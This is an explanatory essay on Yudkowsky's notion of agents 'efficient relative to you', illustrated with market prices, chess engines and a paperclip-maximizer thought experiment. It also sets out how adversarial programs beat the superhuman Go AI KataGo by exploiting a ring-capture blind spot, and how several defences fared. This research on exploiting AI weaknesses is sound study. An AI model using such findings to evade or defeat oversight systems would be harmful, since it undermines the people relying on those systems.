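# Yudkowsky's "efficient relative to you": market prices and Stockfish as models of superintelligence

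## What does it mean to be "efficient relative to you"?

An agent is "efficient relative to you" if it makes no error, within some domain, that you could systematically predict in advance. Such an agent can be wrong, but you cannot tell beforehand how it will be wrong, and you cannot think of a better way to reach its goals than the one it picks. The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American artificial intelligence researcher and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who uses it to describe what people should expect of a superintelligence. By superintelligence he means an agent that outdoes every human, and all of humanity, at every cognitive task. He uses two existing things as models for it, the price of a heavily traded share and the chess program Stockfish.

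Yudkowsky took the word "efficient" from economics, and an example about a share price shows why. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online material for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares imagine an uncle who liked playing Super Mario Bros. The uncle concludes that Nintendo will make a lot of money and buys its shares at $14.81. But whoever sold him the shares had presumably heard of Super Mario too, and still preferred to have the $14.81.

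The seller may manage a pension fund and never have touched a video game, but that makes no difference. Suppose nobody in finance knows about the game and the share costs a dollar. Then one hedge fund finds out and starts buying. To get more shares, it has to offer more than the last seller took, so the price climbs. The fund keeps buying until knowing about Super Mario no longer earns it anything. From then on, the price is about what it would be if every trader knew about the game, even if most of them don't. Professional traders compete by milliseconds to buy first, so by the time the uncle buys, the price already reflects the fact he hopes to profit from.

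In economics, the efficient market hypothesis is the general claim that prices in heavily traded markets already reflect available information, so it is very hard to profit by predicting them. Yudkowsky and Soares think the name is unfortunate, because people hear "efficient" and start arguing over whether markets are wise or fair. They would have preferred "inexploitable prices".

Yudkowsky had extended the idea from prices to agents years earlier in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a page on Arbital, a website meant as a successor to Wikipedia. The project ended in 2017, and the team behind the forum LessWrong moved its contents there in 2025 (*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*). The page can't be dated exactly, but *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* (2025) dates the writing on Arbital to about 2015–2017. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* divides the concept into efficiency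 in what an agent believes and efficiency in what it does.

### Estimates and actions

Epistemic efficiency is about estimates. Ask a superintelligence how many hydrogen atoms there are in a star. It will get the number wrong, since nobody can count them. What you should not think is that it will guess 10% too low because hydrogen is light and it may overlook that. If you can think of the point, so can the superintelligence, and it can apply the same correction. Call the true number *q*, the agent's estimate *a*, and everything you know *I* (including the estimate, if you have seen it). The agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if

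E[*a* − *q* | *I*] = 0

The formula means that, given everything you know, the expected error is zero. The actual error may be enormous, but you can't predict its direction. For a share, *a* is today's price and *q* is the price some weeks from now, and the formula holds once you set aside the ordinary return that investors get for bearing risk.

Instrumental efficiency is about action. The agent's strategy does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as any strategy you can describe. Write *U* for how well an outcome satisfies those preferences and *s** for the strategy the agent chooses. Then

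E[*U*(*s**)] ≥ E[*U*(*s*)] for every strategy *s* in the domain that you can think of

Arbital illustrates this with a paperclip maximizer, an agent that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. Somebody claims that the maximizer would follow strategy X, such as buying paperclips in shops. You think of strategy Y, such as buying the factory, which would yield more paperclips. You can conclude that the maximizer will not do X, but not that it will do Y, because it may know of something better than either. If it does X after all, then either Y has a flaw you missed or X yields more than you thought.

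So the inequality compares what the strategies are actually worth, and if your calculations disagree with the agent's choice, you doubt them. This reasoning could become an excuse for never admitting that a prediction failed. Yudkowsky advises starting with the plain conclusion that a paperclip maximizer would not do X because Y makes more paperclips, and turning to the other two conclusions only if it visibly does X.

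The rule is mostly useful for rejecting bad stories. In the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, an AI that wants to exterminate life on Earth straps rockets to a city to drop it like a meteor. In December 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's chatbot model, whether Ultron had better options, and it listed several, including an engineered virus. Ultron is not efficient relative to the audience or the chatbot, because both can find better options that it missed.

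Both definitions require breadth as well as skill. If the truth were sometimes a hypothesis that you can consider and the agent cannot, you would predict better than the agent in those cases, however well it handled the rest. Likewise, the agent must be able to think of any useful strategy that you can.

### Relative to whom, and at what?

Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, is instrumentally efficient relative to most people who play chess. When he makes a move that looks bad to you, you look at the board again to find out what you missed. Carlsen may well play losing moves against Stockfish, so he is not efficient relative to Stockfish. But he remains efficient relative to you, because you couldn't find the better moves without help. Outside chess, nobody has to defer to him in this way.

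"Efficient relative to you" is a much stronger claim than "smarter than you". A friend who is moderately better than you at chess will usually win, but will occasionally make a blunder that you correctly recognise as one. Yudkowsky and Soares's term applies only when the gap is so large that you doubt your own analysis when a move looks bad.

The most extreme case is an agent that is efficient in both senses, in every domain, relative to all of humanity. Arbital calls such an agent simply "efficient", and "almost surely superintelligent". None existed when Yudkowsky wrote the page. There were perfect tic-tac-toe players, but he thought the chess programs of the time were efficient only relative to ordinary players, and weren't so strong that every apparent mistake had to be secretly clever.

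### Why would an agent be efficient?

The case for expecting efficiency is that the agent can correct its own errors. If it can think of your reason for expecting its hydrogen estimate to be low, it will correct the estimate before you can exploit the error. A commenter on the Arbital page turned this into a short proof by contradiction. The proof assumes that an AI never keeps a bias it knows about, and that a superintelligence is better than people at predicting the remaining error in its own predictions. If a person could predict such an error, the superintelligence could too. It would then know about the bias and would already have removed it, so the person's prediction would be wrong.

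Probability theory gives a tidier version. Suppose the agent knows everything you know, the two of you started from the same prior probabilities, and the agent's estimate is the expected value of *q* given everything it knows. The law of iterated expectations then gives the formula above. The agent's extra knowledge may push its estimate up or down, but given what you know, its expected error is zero.

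The argument depends almost entirely on the commenter's second assumption, which is not obviously true of every strong agent. An agent can be good at a task without being good at spotting its own mistakes in it. A builder knows far more about kitchens than the neighbours do, but they may still correctly predict that the builder's own kitchen will be finished late. The assumption holds by definition for a superintelligence, because spotting its own errors is one of the cognitive tasks at which it beats everyone. Somebody would have to check whether it holds for an actual machine that is merely excellent at most things.

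### How well do market prices fit?

A large fall in a share price is not by itself evidence against the efficient market hypothesis, though it is the evidence people cite most often. Suppose a share costs $100 and has a 90% chance of gaining $1 next month and a 10% chance of losing $9. The expected change is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so the price is efficient even if the share then falls 9%. To refute efficiency, you would need to have known in advance when the fall would come. Arbital gives the same reason for suspecting anyone who earns steadily by selling options with a simple strategy, since they may be collecting the small gains and not yet have had the rare large loss.

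A better test is to look at people whose job is to beat the market. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), in *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, found that 67% of actively managed funds investing in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 index in the first half of 2026. In 2025 it was 79%. Fees explain some of this but not all: Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty, in *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025*, report that 67% of large-company accounts run for institutions trailed the index in 2025 before fees. (When the very largest companies lead the market, most portfolios that hold less of them than the index does will trail it, whatever the skill of the manager, so a single year can mislead.)

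The managers look worse over longer periods. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* reports that three quarters of active funds trailed passive funds over ten years. Among funds that buy large, fast-growing American companies, 5% survived the decade and beat their passive benchmark, and fewer than 1% did so over two decades.

Some funds do well in any given year, so a better test of skill is whether the same ones keep doing well. If results were random, a fund in the top half one year would have a one in sixteen chance of staying there for the next four. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024* found that American stock funds did so less often than that. No fund for mid-sized companies that ranked in the top quarter in 2021 was still there at the end of five years, according to Advisor Perspectives' *S&P Persistence Scorecard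 Reveals Universal Struggles for Active Strategies* (2026). S&P has a commercial interest in index investing, but figures from elsewhere point the same way. Funds Society reports that in a separate semi-annual comparison of active and passive funds, large-company managers had a success rate of 27% in the year to June 2026.

The pattern varies by market. Ganti and colleagues also report that in the first half of 2026, only 38% of emerging-market funds and 35% of funds investing in small companies outside the United States did worse than their benchmarks. They attribute part of this to managers buying outside their category, where prices were rising faster, so these half-year results don't prove that anyone can predict those markets. But the variation does fit the qualification "within a domain", because Yudkowsky's model is the short-term price of a heavily traded asset and he never extended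 it to all prices.

Theory also rules out perfectly efficient prices. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that gathering information costs money. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could earn back that cost, so nobody would gather any, and prices would then have no information to reflect. The market settles where prices are just wrong enough to cover the cost of research. A few well-equipped traders can therefore profit from prices that are efficient relative to everybody else. This counts against the absolute form of the hypothesis but not the relative one.

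The COVID crash of 2020 is harder to reconcile with market efficiency. The S&P 500 reached a record on 19 February and lost about a third of its value by 23 March, though news of the epidemic had been public for weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some of their friends made good money by predicting the crash. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, Yudkowsky cited Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, who reported huge profits from put options, contracts that gain value when prices fall or when traders expect turbulence. Dai had guessed that people would soon notice the virus and that these options would then cost more.

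These people used public information, which should not work if the hypothesis is true. But the evidence consists of a few winners' own reports, and nobody has counted the similar bets that failed. Dai later mentioned losing almost all of the gain. The successful guess was also narrow, since Yudkowsky doubts that anyone foresaw the whole sequence of the crash, a steeper recovery and then high inflation. He and Soares hold that you can't beat the market "in most stocks most of the time". So a few people have occasionally predicted the market's errors, although the market is used here as a model of an agent whose errors you can never predict.

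### Correct prices and inexploitable ones

A price can be visibly wrong and still offer nobody a profit. Houses are the usual example. If a town's houses are plainly too expensive, a sceptic can decline to buy one but has no practical way to sell a particular house short, which would mean borrowing it, selling it now and buying it back for less later. The optimists therefore go on setting the price. That price is inexploitable but incorrect, and it is not efficient in the epistemic sense because you can say in which direction it is wrong. So failure to beat the market is direct evidence only that prices are inexploitable. To infer that they are also right, you need some reason to think that anyone who knew better could have profited by trading on that knowledge.

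A good deal hangs on this in the sharpest objection that anyone has drawn from markets against Yudkowsky's own forecasts. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *AGI and the EMH*, asked what bond prices implied about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. If people expect to be dead soon, they have no reason to save. If they expect to be fabulously rich soon, they have little reason either. In both cases lenders become scarce and the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, goes up. A standard formula expresses this:

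*r* = *ρ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real rate, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future (including their chance of dying), *g* is the economy's growth rate, and *γ* measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *γ* at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, which some forecasters expected from advanced AI, gives 31%.

Actual rates were far lower. The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. A fuller version of the model, using the forecasts of the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, predicted 5.9%, against 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI. An even chance of transformative AI within five years would have added 13 percentage points, though real rates in Chow and colleagues' data had never passed 5%. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or traders were leaving roughly a trillion dollars unclaimed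 in government bonds, and they leaned towards the first. That choice is uncomfortable for someone who tells the uncle to respect Nintendo's stock price and also thinks that AI may soon kill everyone.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the bond price was inexploitable but carried no information about doom. Prices carry information about the future because traders who foresee an event make money once it happens and everyone else agrees that it has. A trader who bets on the end of the world won't be alive to collect if he is right, and will be fired if he is wrong. In his view, the price reflected that traders did not expect everyone else to start believing in doom within the next few years, and he thought they were right about that. He added that hardly anyone can predict real interest rates after a strange event, even if they know about the event in advance. Someone who knew about the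 pandemic early could still have lost money on bonds.

I would be a mistake to treat that as settling the matter.

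## How can you predict that Stockfish will win but not how?

You can't predict whether an efficiently priced share will beat or trail its ordinary return. When you play Stockfish, you can't predict which piece it will move next either, but you can be very confident that you will lose. Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure what a smarter agent will do but fairly sure what its actions will achieve.

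Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* takes its name from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whom it quotes. Vinge wanted to write about the first human being with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that once intelligences greater than ours exist, we can no longer extrapolate, and the world passes beyond our understanding.

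In *Expected Creative Surprises*, posted on 24 October 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that he can't predict a superior player's moves but can predict his own defeat, and that each surprising move makes him more confident that he will lose. In *Belief in Intelligence*, also from 2008, he asked what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays better than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and would guess the same next move for both. He answered that holding this belief means predicting that the game will end in a win for Kasparov.

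He compared this to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, where he can predict that they will arrive but not which turns the friend will take.

### The imitation argument

If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, you could play those moves yourself and be as strong as Deep Blue. You are not that strong, so you can't predict all its moves. Neither could its programmers, who had to give up foreseeing its moves to build something that played better than they did.

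You can still predict some of Deep Blue's moves. If you capture its queen and it can take back, it will almost certainly do so, and a beginner can see that. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, made a similar point about people when critics alleged that Vladimir Kramnik, another world champion, had matched a computer's moves suspiciously often. In some positions, only one move holds the defence or starts an attack, Regan told the university, and a top player will probably find it, as a computer would.

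In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) used a statistical model to estimate how often players pick the engine's move in several sets of high-level games. They projected that a player rated 2500, about grandmaster level, would play the engine's first choice in 48% to 55% of positions. For a player rated 3050, above any human, the figure was 57% to 66%. The rates were higher in games with more forced moves.

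Weaker players agree with engines less often. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that Stockfish chooses the same move as an online player rated 1100 about 35% of the time. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports tests of many versions of Stockfish and of Leela, another strong engine. None matched human moves more than about 46% of the time at any skill level tested.

These rates are a rough guide to how well people could predict an engine, because the best most players can do is name the move they would choose themselves. A grandmaster would be right about half the time, though a wrong guess may be as good a move as the engine's. But the imitation argument is about whole games. If each guess had an independent 50% chance of being right, the chance of getting 40 in a row would be about one in a trillion.

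A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also asked whether you could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program with pencil and paper. In theory you could, though it would take impossibly long. The principle therefore applies only to people predicting "without machine aid". Someone who executes the program by hand is acting as a very slow computer running Deep Blue, and so will play as well as Deep Blue.

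### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Being unpredictable doesn't make a player strong. A program that picks moves at random is even harder to predict than Deep Blue, but you will beat it easily. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. At each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. You therefore assign the same probabilities to both programs' next moves, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

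An example with invented numbers shows how this can be consistent. Deep Blue has three moves to consider. Move A gives it a 70% chance of winning. Move B seems to give it 50% and move C only 20%, but you can't calculate everything, and one of them may be better than it looks. You think there is a 30% chance that B really gives it 80%, and a 10% chance that C really gives it 90%. You are sure that B and C aren't both better than they look.

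Deep Blue searches far enough to find any move's hidden point, and it plays the best move. You therefore give it a 60% chance of playing A, 30% for B and 10% for C, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with the same odds. Deep Blue plays the rest of the game in both cases, so any difference in results comes from this one choice.

| | Your probability for the move | Winning chance if Deep Blue chose it | Winning chance if RandomBlue chose it |
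|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | – | 75% | 62% |
| After A | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| After B | 30% | 80% | 59% |
| After C | 10% | 90% | 27% |

If Deep Blue plays C, you learn that C had a hidden point, because otherwise A would have been better. Your estimate of its chances of winning rises from 75% to 90%. If RandomBlue plays C, you learn nothing about the position, because a random draw doesn't depend on hidden points. C is still nine times as likely to be bad as good, so your estimate of RandomBlue's chances falls to 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90% = 27%.

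RandomBlue also picks its move at random again every turn. Over 40 choices like this one, it would have about a 98% chance of playing C at least once when C was a blunder. So you expect it to lose the game, even though your predictions for any single move are the same for RandomBlue and Deep Blue.

The difference exists only because you can't work out all the consequences of a move. Both players see the whole board in chess, so the rules and the position determine whether C has a hidden point. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would know the answer and would give the best move a probability of 100%. RandomBlue would then play that move too, and the two programs would be equally strong. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* made the same point, saying that if Kasparov could solve chess, a program drawing moves from his probabilities would have solved it too.

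RandomBlue also helps answer a commenter's objection to *Belief in Intelligence*. The commenter argued that the same reasoning would make gravity a genius, because you can't predict how a pinball will bounce but you know it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another commenter replied that if you knew the probability of every bounce, you could calculate that the ball would reach the bottom. Knowing the probability of each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to show that he will win, because you also need to know that he is choosing his moves to win.

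### The time machine

Yudkowsky has a second thought experiment for agents that are efficient in their actions. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* replaces the paperclip maximizer with a machine that has no mind. The machine checks how many paperclips the future would contain for every possible output, then produces the output that leads to the most.

The time machine metaphor is meant to stop people from imagining that they could persuade the agent. If you picture the maximizer as a person, you may imagine explaining to it that humans are productive and that it would get more paperclips by trading with them. Nobody tries to persuade a time machine, so you ask instead whether the future with trade or the one without contains more paperclips. The metaphor allows for a bargain if trade would produce more paperclips, but not for one that depends on the agent being moved by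 your speech.

In 1985, people could describe a chess engine in psychological terms. They could say, for example, that it liked to move its queen, and be right that it did so too often. By 2015, engines were so good that a person without a computer could no longer find such habits, and the only useful explanation for a move was that it probably led to a win. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), Yudkowsky wrote that you should assign the same probabilities to a modern chess program's next move as you would to a time machine's.

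The time machine metaphor overstates what the agent can do. A time machine could unlock a 4096-bit encryption key at once by trying the output that turns out to be right, but a superintelligence would have to compute the key or get it some other way. Stockfish doesn't play perfect chess either, even if you can't predict its errors.

You also need good reason to trust the program before you treat its strange moves as clever. Yudkowsky wrote about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, during its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a note that the loss had at least partly invalidated his comments. If a program may have a bug, an odd move is evidence partly of a hidden strength and partly of the bug.

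### How sure is the win?

Chess ratings put a number on the prediction. In the Elo system, the expected score of a player rated *R*₁ against a player rated *R*₂ is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Regan (2024), in *Time and Difficulty*, lists Stockfish 16 at 3544. The highest rating that Magnus Carlsen had reached by May 2014 was 2882, according to Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. The difference is 662 points, which gives Stockfish an expected score of 97.8%. With a rating of 3700 it would be 99.1%.

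An expected score of 97.8% is not a 97.8% chance of winning. The formula doesn't predict how many games end in draws, according to an article on the chess site Lichess. If Stockfish never lost, it would win about 95.7% of the games and draw the other 4.3%.

The bigger problem is that the two ratings come from different pools. Engines get theirs mostly by playing other engines, and Regan warns that such games "do not connect into the human rating system". He counted only a few hundred games in 40 years of notable human-computer matches, far too few to link the two scales for each new engine. So the 97.8% figure illustrates the calculation and isn't a measured result. Your own chances are worse than Carlsen's, since the formula gives Stockfish 99.999% against a club player rated 1600.

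### What the prediction depends on

To predict the outcome, you need to know what the agent is trying to do. You can predict that the ride will end at the airport only if you know your friend wants you to catch the flight. A Stockfish set to lose as quickly as possible would be just as hard to predict move by move but would produce the opposite result. If you don't know the goal, you can still infer a little. Arbital's example is an alien machine with superconducting cables. You could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for, but you couldn't say what the machine would produce.

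You also need evidence that the agent can reach its goal. One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* thought there was nothing mysterious about predicting an outcome without knowing the steps. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will switch on. You can do this because you know how the thermostat works, whereas your prediction that Kasparov will win relies on his record of beating other masters. Stockfish has a record too, but for an agent that has never played, you would need some other reason to expect a win.

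The position must still be winnable. Nearly everyone who studies chess believes that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so even a perfect player wins only if its opponent makes a mistake. If the stronger player starts with too few pieces, its skill may not be enough to win.

Finally, the game has to be too complicated for you to play perfectly. Once you know how to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, for example, no superintelligence can beat you or surprise you with a brilliant move.

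It matters who knows the solution, though. King and queen against king and rook is usually a win for the queen, and the computer scientist Ken Thompson calculated perfect play for every position of this ending. In 1978 he gave the side with the queen to the grandmaster Walter Browne and had his program Belle defend with the rook. Players had assumed the rook must stay close to its king, but Belle moved it far away, and Browne failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allowed. After studying the ending at length, he tried again and captured the rook on move 50.

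## Do superhuman game programs make mistakes that people can see?

Belle's strange rook moves were correct, because Thompson had worked out the whole ending in advance. Nobody has worked out chess as a whole, so a strange move by Stockfish could be a real mistake. Yudkowsky allowed for this on Arbital by making an exception for "an International Grandmaster with hours to think about the game".

In interviews in 2023, Yudkowsky dropped the exception and said that you can't do better than Stockfish's move. The two statements may not conflict, since engines had improved in the meantime and few of his listeners were grandmasters. But even a beginner judges some positions better than Stockfish does.

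### Fortresses in chess

A fortress is a position in which the side with less material can't be beaten because the other side can't break through. The LessWrong post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example. White has extra pieces, including rooks, but they can't achieve anything, so Black can leave them alone and move the king around for the rest of the game. Someone who has just learned the rules can see that this is a draw, but Stockfish rates it as clearly winning for White.

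Stockfish relies mainly on searching many moves ahead. A player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. When neither side can make progress, Stockfish evaluates the position as a draw only once its search reaches that point, which is 100 half-moves away when the count starts. A person can see that nothing will ever change without looking that far ahead.

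Stockfish's rating of a position is an estimate, and here you know in advance that it is too high for White. In such positions, Stockfish is not epistemically efficient even relative to a beginner. Its moves may still be fine, and in this example it loses nothing by the misjudgement because White can't win whatever it plays. Stockfish would lose half a point if it gave up a winning position to enter one like this. The post's author recalls a puzzle in which the engine recommended a supposedly winning line that led only to a fortress, but has since lost the position, so nobody can check it.

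A commenter on the post explained why the fault has lasted. Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes a long series of games between versions of the program. Code to recognise fortresses makes the program more complicated and wins few extra games, because fortresses are rare. The commenter thought it would be fairly easy to build a slightly weaker Stockfish without the fault. The commenter also mentioned recent progress, so newer versions may get some fortresses right.

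### Deep Blue's random move

You can also be wrong to assume that a strange move is clever. On 3 May 1997, Deep Blue was losing the first game of its match against Kasparov when it made a rook move that lost at once. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of its builders, wrote in his book *Behind Deep Blue* that a bug in how the program handled its thinking time made it play this move instead of the rook move it had selected, which would have prolonged the game. The same bug had caused a random move that gave away a pawn in a training game. In the online discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the chess programmer Robert Hyatt at first called the story nonsense, but accepted that the bug was real after another participant quoted Hsu's book.

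In the popular version of the story, Kasparov mistook the blunder for genius. According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, he spent the evening studying the move with his own chess computer and concluded that it showed how deeply Deep Blue was calculating. Murray Campbell, another of the builders, made a more cautious claim, telling the statistician Nate Silver that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue", as quoted by MacSurfer.

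The evidence about what Kasparov thought is second-hand, and Hyatt had never seen him say anything of the kind. Kasparov was visibly shaken by the second game, in which Deep Blue passed up an apparent chance to win material and made a quiet bishop move instead. He suspected that a human had helped it. The bug did not cause this move, although a 2012 story by Klint Finley seems to say it did. Deep Blue's log shows that the program preferred a queen move to win material until it searched one level deeper, where that move's score fell below the bishop move's. Hyatt's program, Crafty, made the same switch.

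The end of the second game is a better example of too much deference. Friedel (2014), in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, reprints a 1997 analysis by the grandmaster John Nunn, which shows that Deep Blue gave up a winning position with a mistaken king move and that Kasparov could then have drawn. Kasparov resigned instead. One participant in the discussion with Hyatt suggested that Kasparov had overrated the machine since the first game. Nobody can establish that, but anyone who trusted Deep Blue not to allow a draw would have missed this one.

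### The ring in Go

Go provides much stronger evidence, because people can trigger the mistake on demand. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and connected stones of one colour form a group. You capture a group by filling all its liberties, which are the empty points next to it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They used an adversary, a program trained solely to beat KataGo by provoking its mistakes. It started with a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo, weaker ones first. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

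The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no search, and a simple rule about passing stopped it. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against KataGo with the rule in place.

The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a measure of how many positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at that setting KataGo is much stronger than any human. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

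The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by letting KataGo surround one of the adversary's groups with a large ring of connected stones, then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chances of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the problem only one move before the capture.

KataGo's author, David Wu, thinks the program miscounts the liberties of a ring of stones. Its network is convolutional, which means that at each layer, a point on the board receives information only from its neighbours. A natural way to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. This works for a line of stones or a branching shape. Now suppose 12 stones form a ring and each touches one liberty of its own. The total reaches 12 after one lap, but nothing marks where the count began, so it can go round again and reach 24. A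 ring that is close to capture can therefore look safe.

Wu was over 70% confident in the general explanation. KataGo usually evaluates the position correctly if you edit the board to break the ring, even if the group inside is still surrounded, which supports the explanation. Wu also estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so KataGo had little chance to learn a better method from playing against itself.

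People can use the trick without a computer. A Go expert who worked on the study learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

### Three attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to set up a small share of its practice games with rings already on the board. The old adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this had fixed the general problem, and tried two other defences. In the first, KataGo went through nine rounds of training in which it learned to beat an adversary and the adversary then learned to beat it again. The second was a new Go program built on a vision transformer,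 a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

They then trained new adversaries against each defence:

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings, December 2023 network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice with rings, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice with rings, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
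| Nine rounds of training | Ring, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo pointlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Training this adversary took 6% as much computing power as training the KataGo network it beat. Against the nine-round defence, the final adversary had used 26% as much computing power in total as the defender, and the separately trained adversary had used less than 5% as much.

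The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions instead of 512. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network dropped from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits. But KataGo needs only about 64 visits to be superhuman, so a program can be far above human level and still lose to the ring attack. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat.

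The transformer result also counts against part of Wu's explanation, since a program without a convolutional network had the same weakness. Wu had said he didn't know whether a transformer would do better. The result doesn't undermine his point that rings are rare in practice games, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that training by self-play causes the weakness.

### Does it count if a computer found the mistake?

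In the online discussion where Wu set out his theory, a commenter objected to saying that humans had beaten KataGo. The commenter argued that if you could query a simulation of Carlsen millions of times and train a program on the answers, it would be doubtful whether you were the one beating him.

The objection is right about how the flaw came to light. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before. An ordinary Go player had no way to predict the blunder until their study, but afterwards an expert could cause it unaided, and novices can easily be taught to defend against it. Once you know about the ring, you can predict that KataGo will overrate its chances, so the error you expect in its estimate is no longer zero. KataGo can therefore stop being efficient relative to you because you read a paper, even if KataGo hasn't changed.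 If "all of humanity" includes people with computers, KataGo was never efficient relative to humanity.

This limits the argument that a strong agent would correct any error you can predict. KataGo can't read a description of its flaw, and it didn't reliably find the flaw even when it searched ten million positions per move. Training on examples protected it against attacks it had seen, but not against variants that look much the same to people. Some people recognise this mistake better than KataGo does, even though it plays Go far better than they do.

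A reply below the Arbital page assumed that an AI that isn't efficient at chess "must not even be able to play superhuman chess". KataGo is a counterexample from Go. But KataGo can't understand an explanation of its error and change its play accordingly, so it doesn't refute the argument as applied to agents that can.

### How large a head start can skill overcome?

In an odds game, the stronger player starts with fewer pieces. One objection is that an AI would begin with far fewer resources than humanity, and odds games are the closest chess equivalent to that situation. In November 2020, the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, after starting two pawns down, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence*.

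Versions of Leela trained for odds games have since done much better. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports a match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in which Leela started without a knight. With 15 minutes per player and 10 extra seconds per move, Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2.

The grandmaster Larry Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, describes three matches in which Leela played Nakamura with a piece missing. Leela drew the match without its queen, which had a very fast time limit. In slower but still fast games, it won 14–2 without a knight and 9.5–4.5 without a rook. Nakamura had expected the missing rook to make more of a difference.

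By March 2026, Leela was giving up its queen for only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to finish ahead of Leela over 30 games. At first, each player had three minutes with no extra time, or a similar limit, and Leela scored over 86% in 300 games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, won 20–14.

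Leela avoids equal exchanges, because a missing piece matters less when many others are on the board. Kaufman's example is that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. Leela also keeps positions closed or complicated and waits for errors.

People do much better when they have time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers 31 games in which the humans had an extra rook and 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move. Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five against players with an average rating of 2166. From these results, Kaufman estimated that a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. In fast games, grandmasters with an average rating of 2714 had won only nine of 59 games with an extra rook. Kaufman put the difference between the two time limits at about 600 Elo points.

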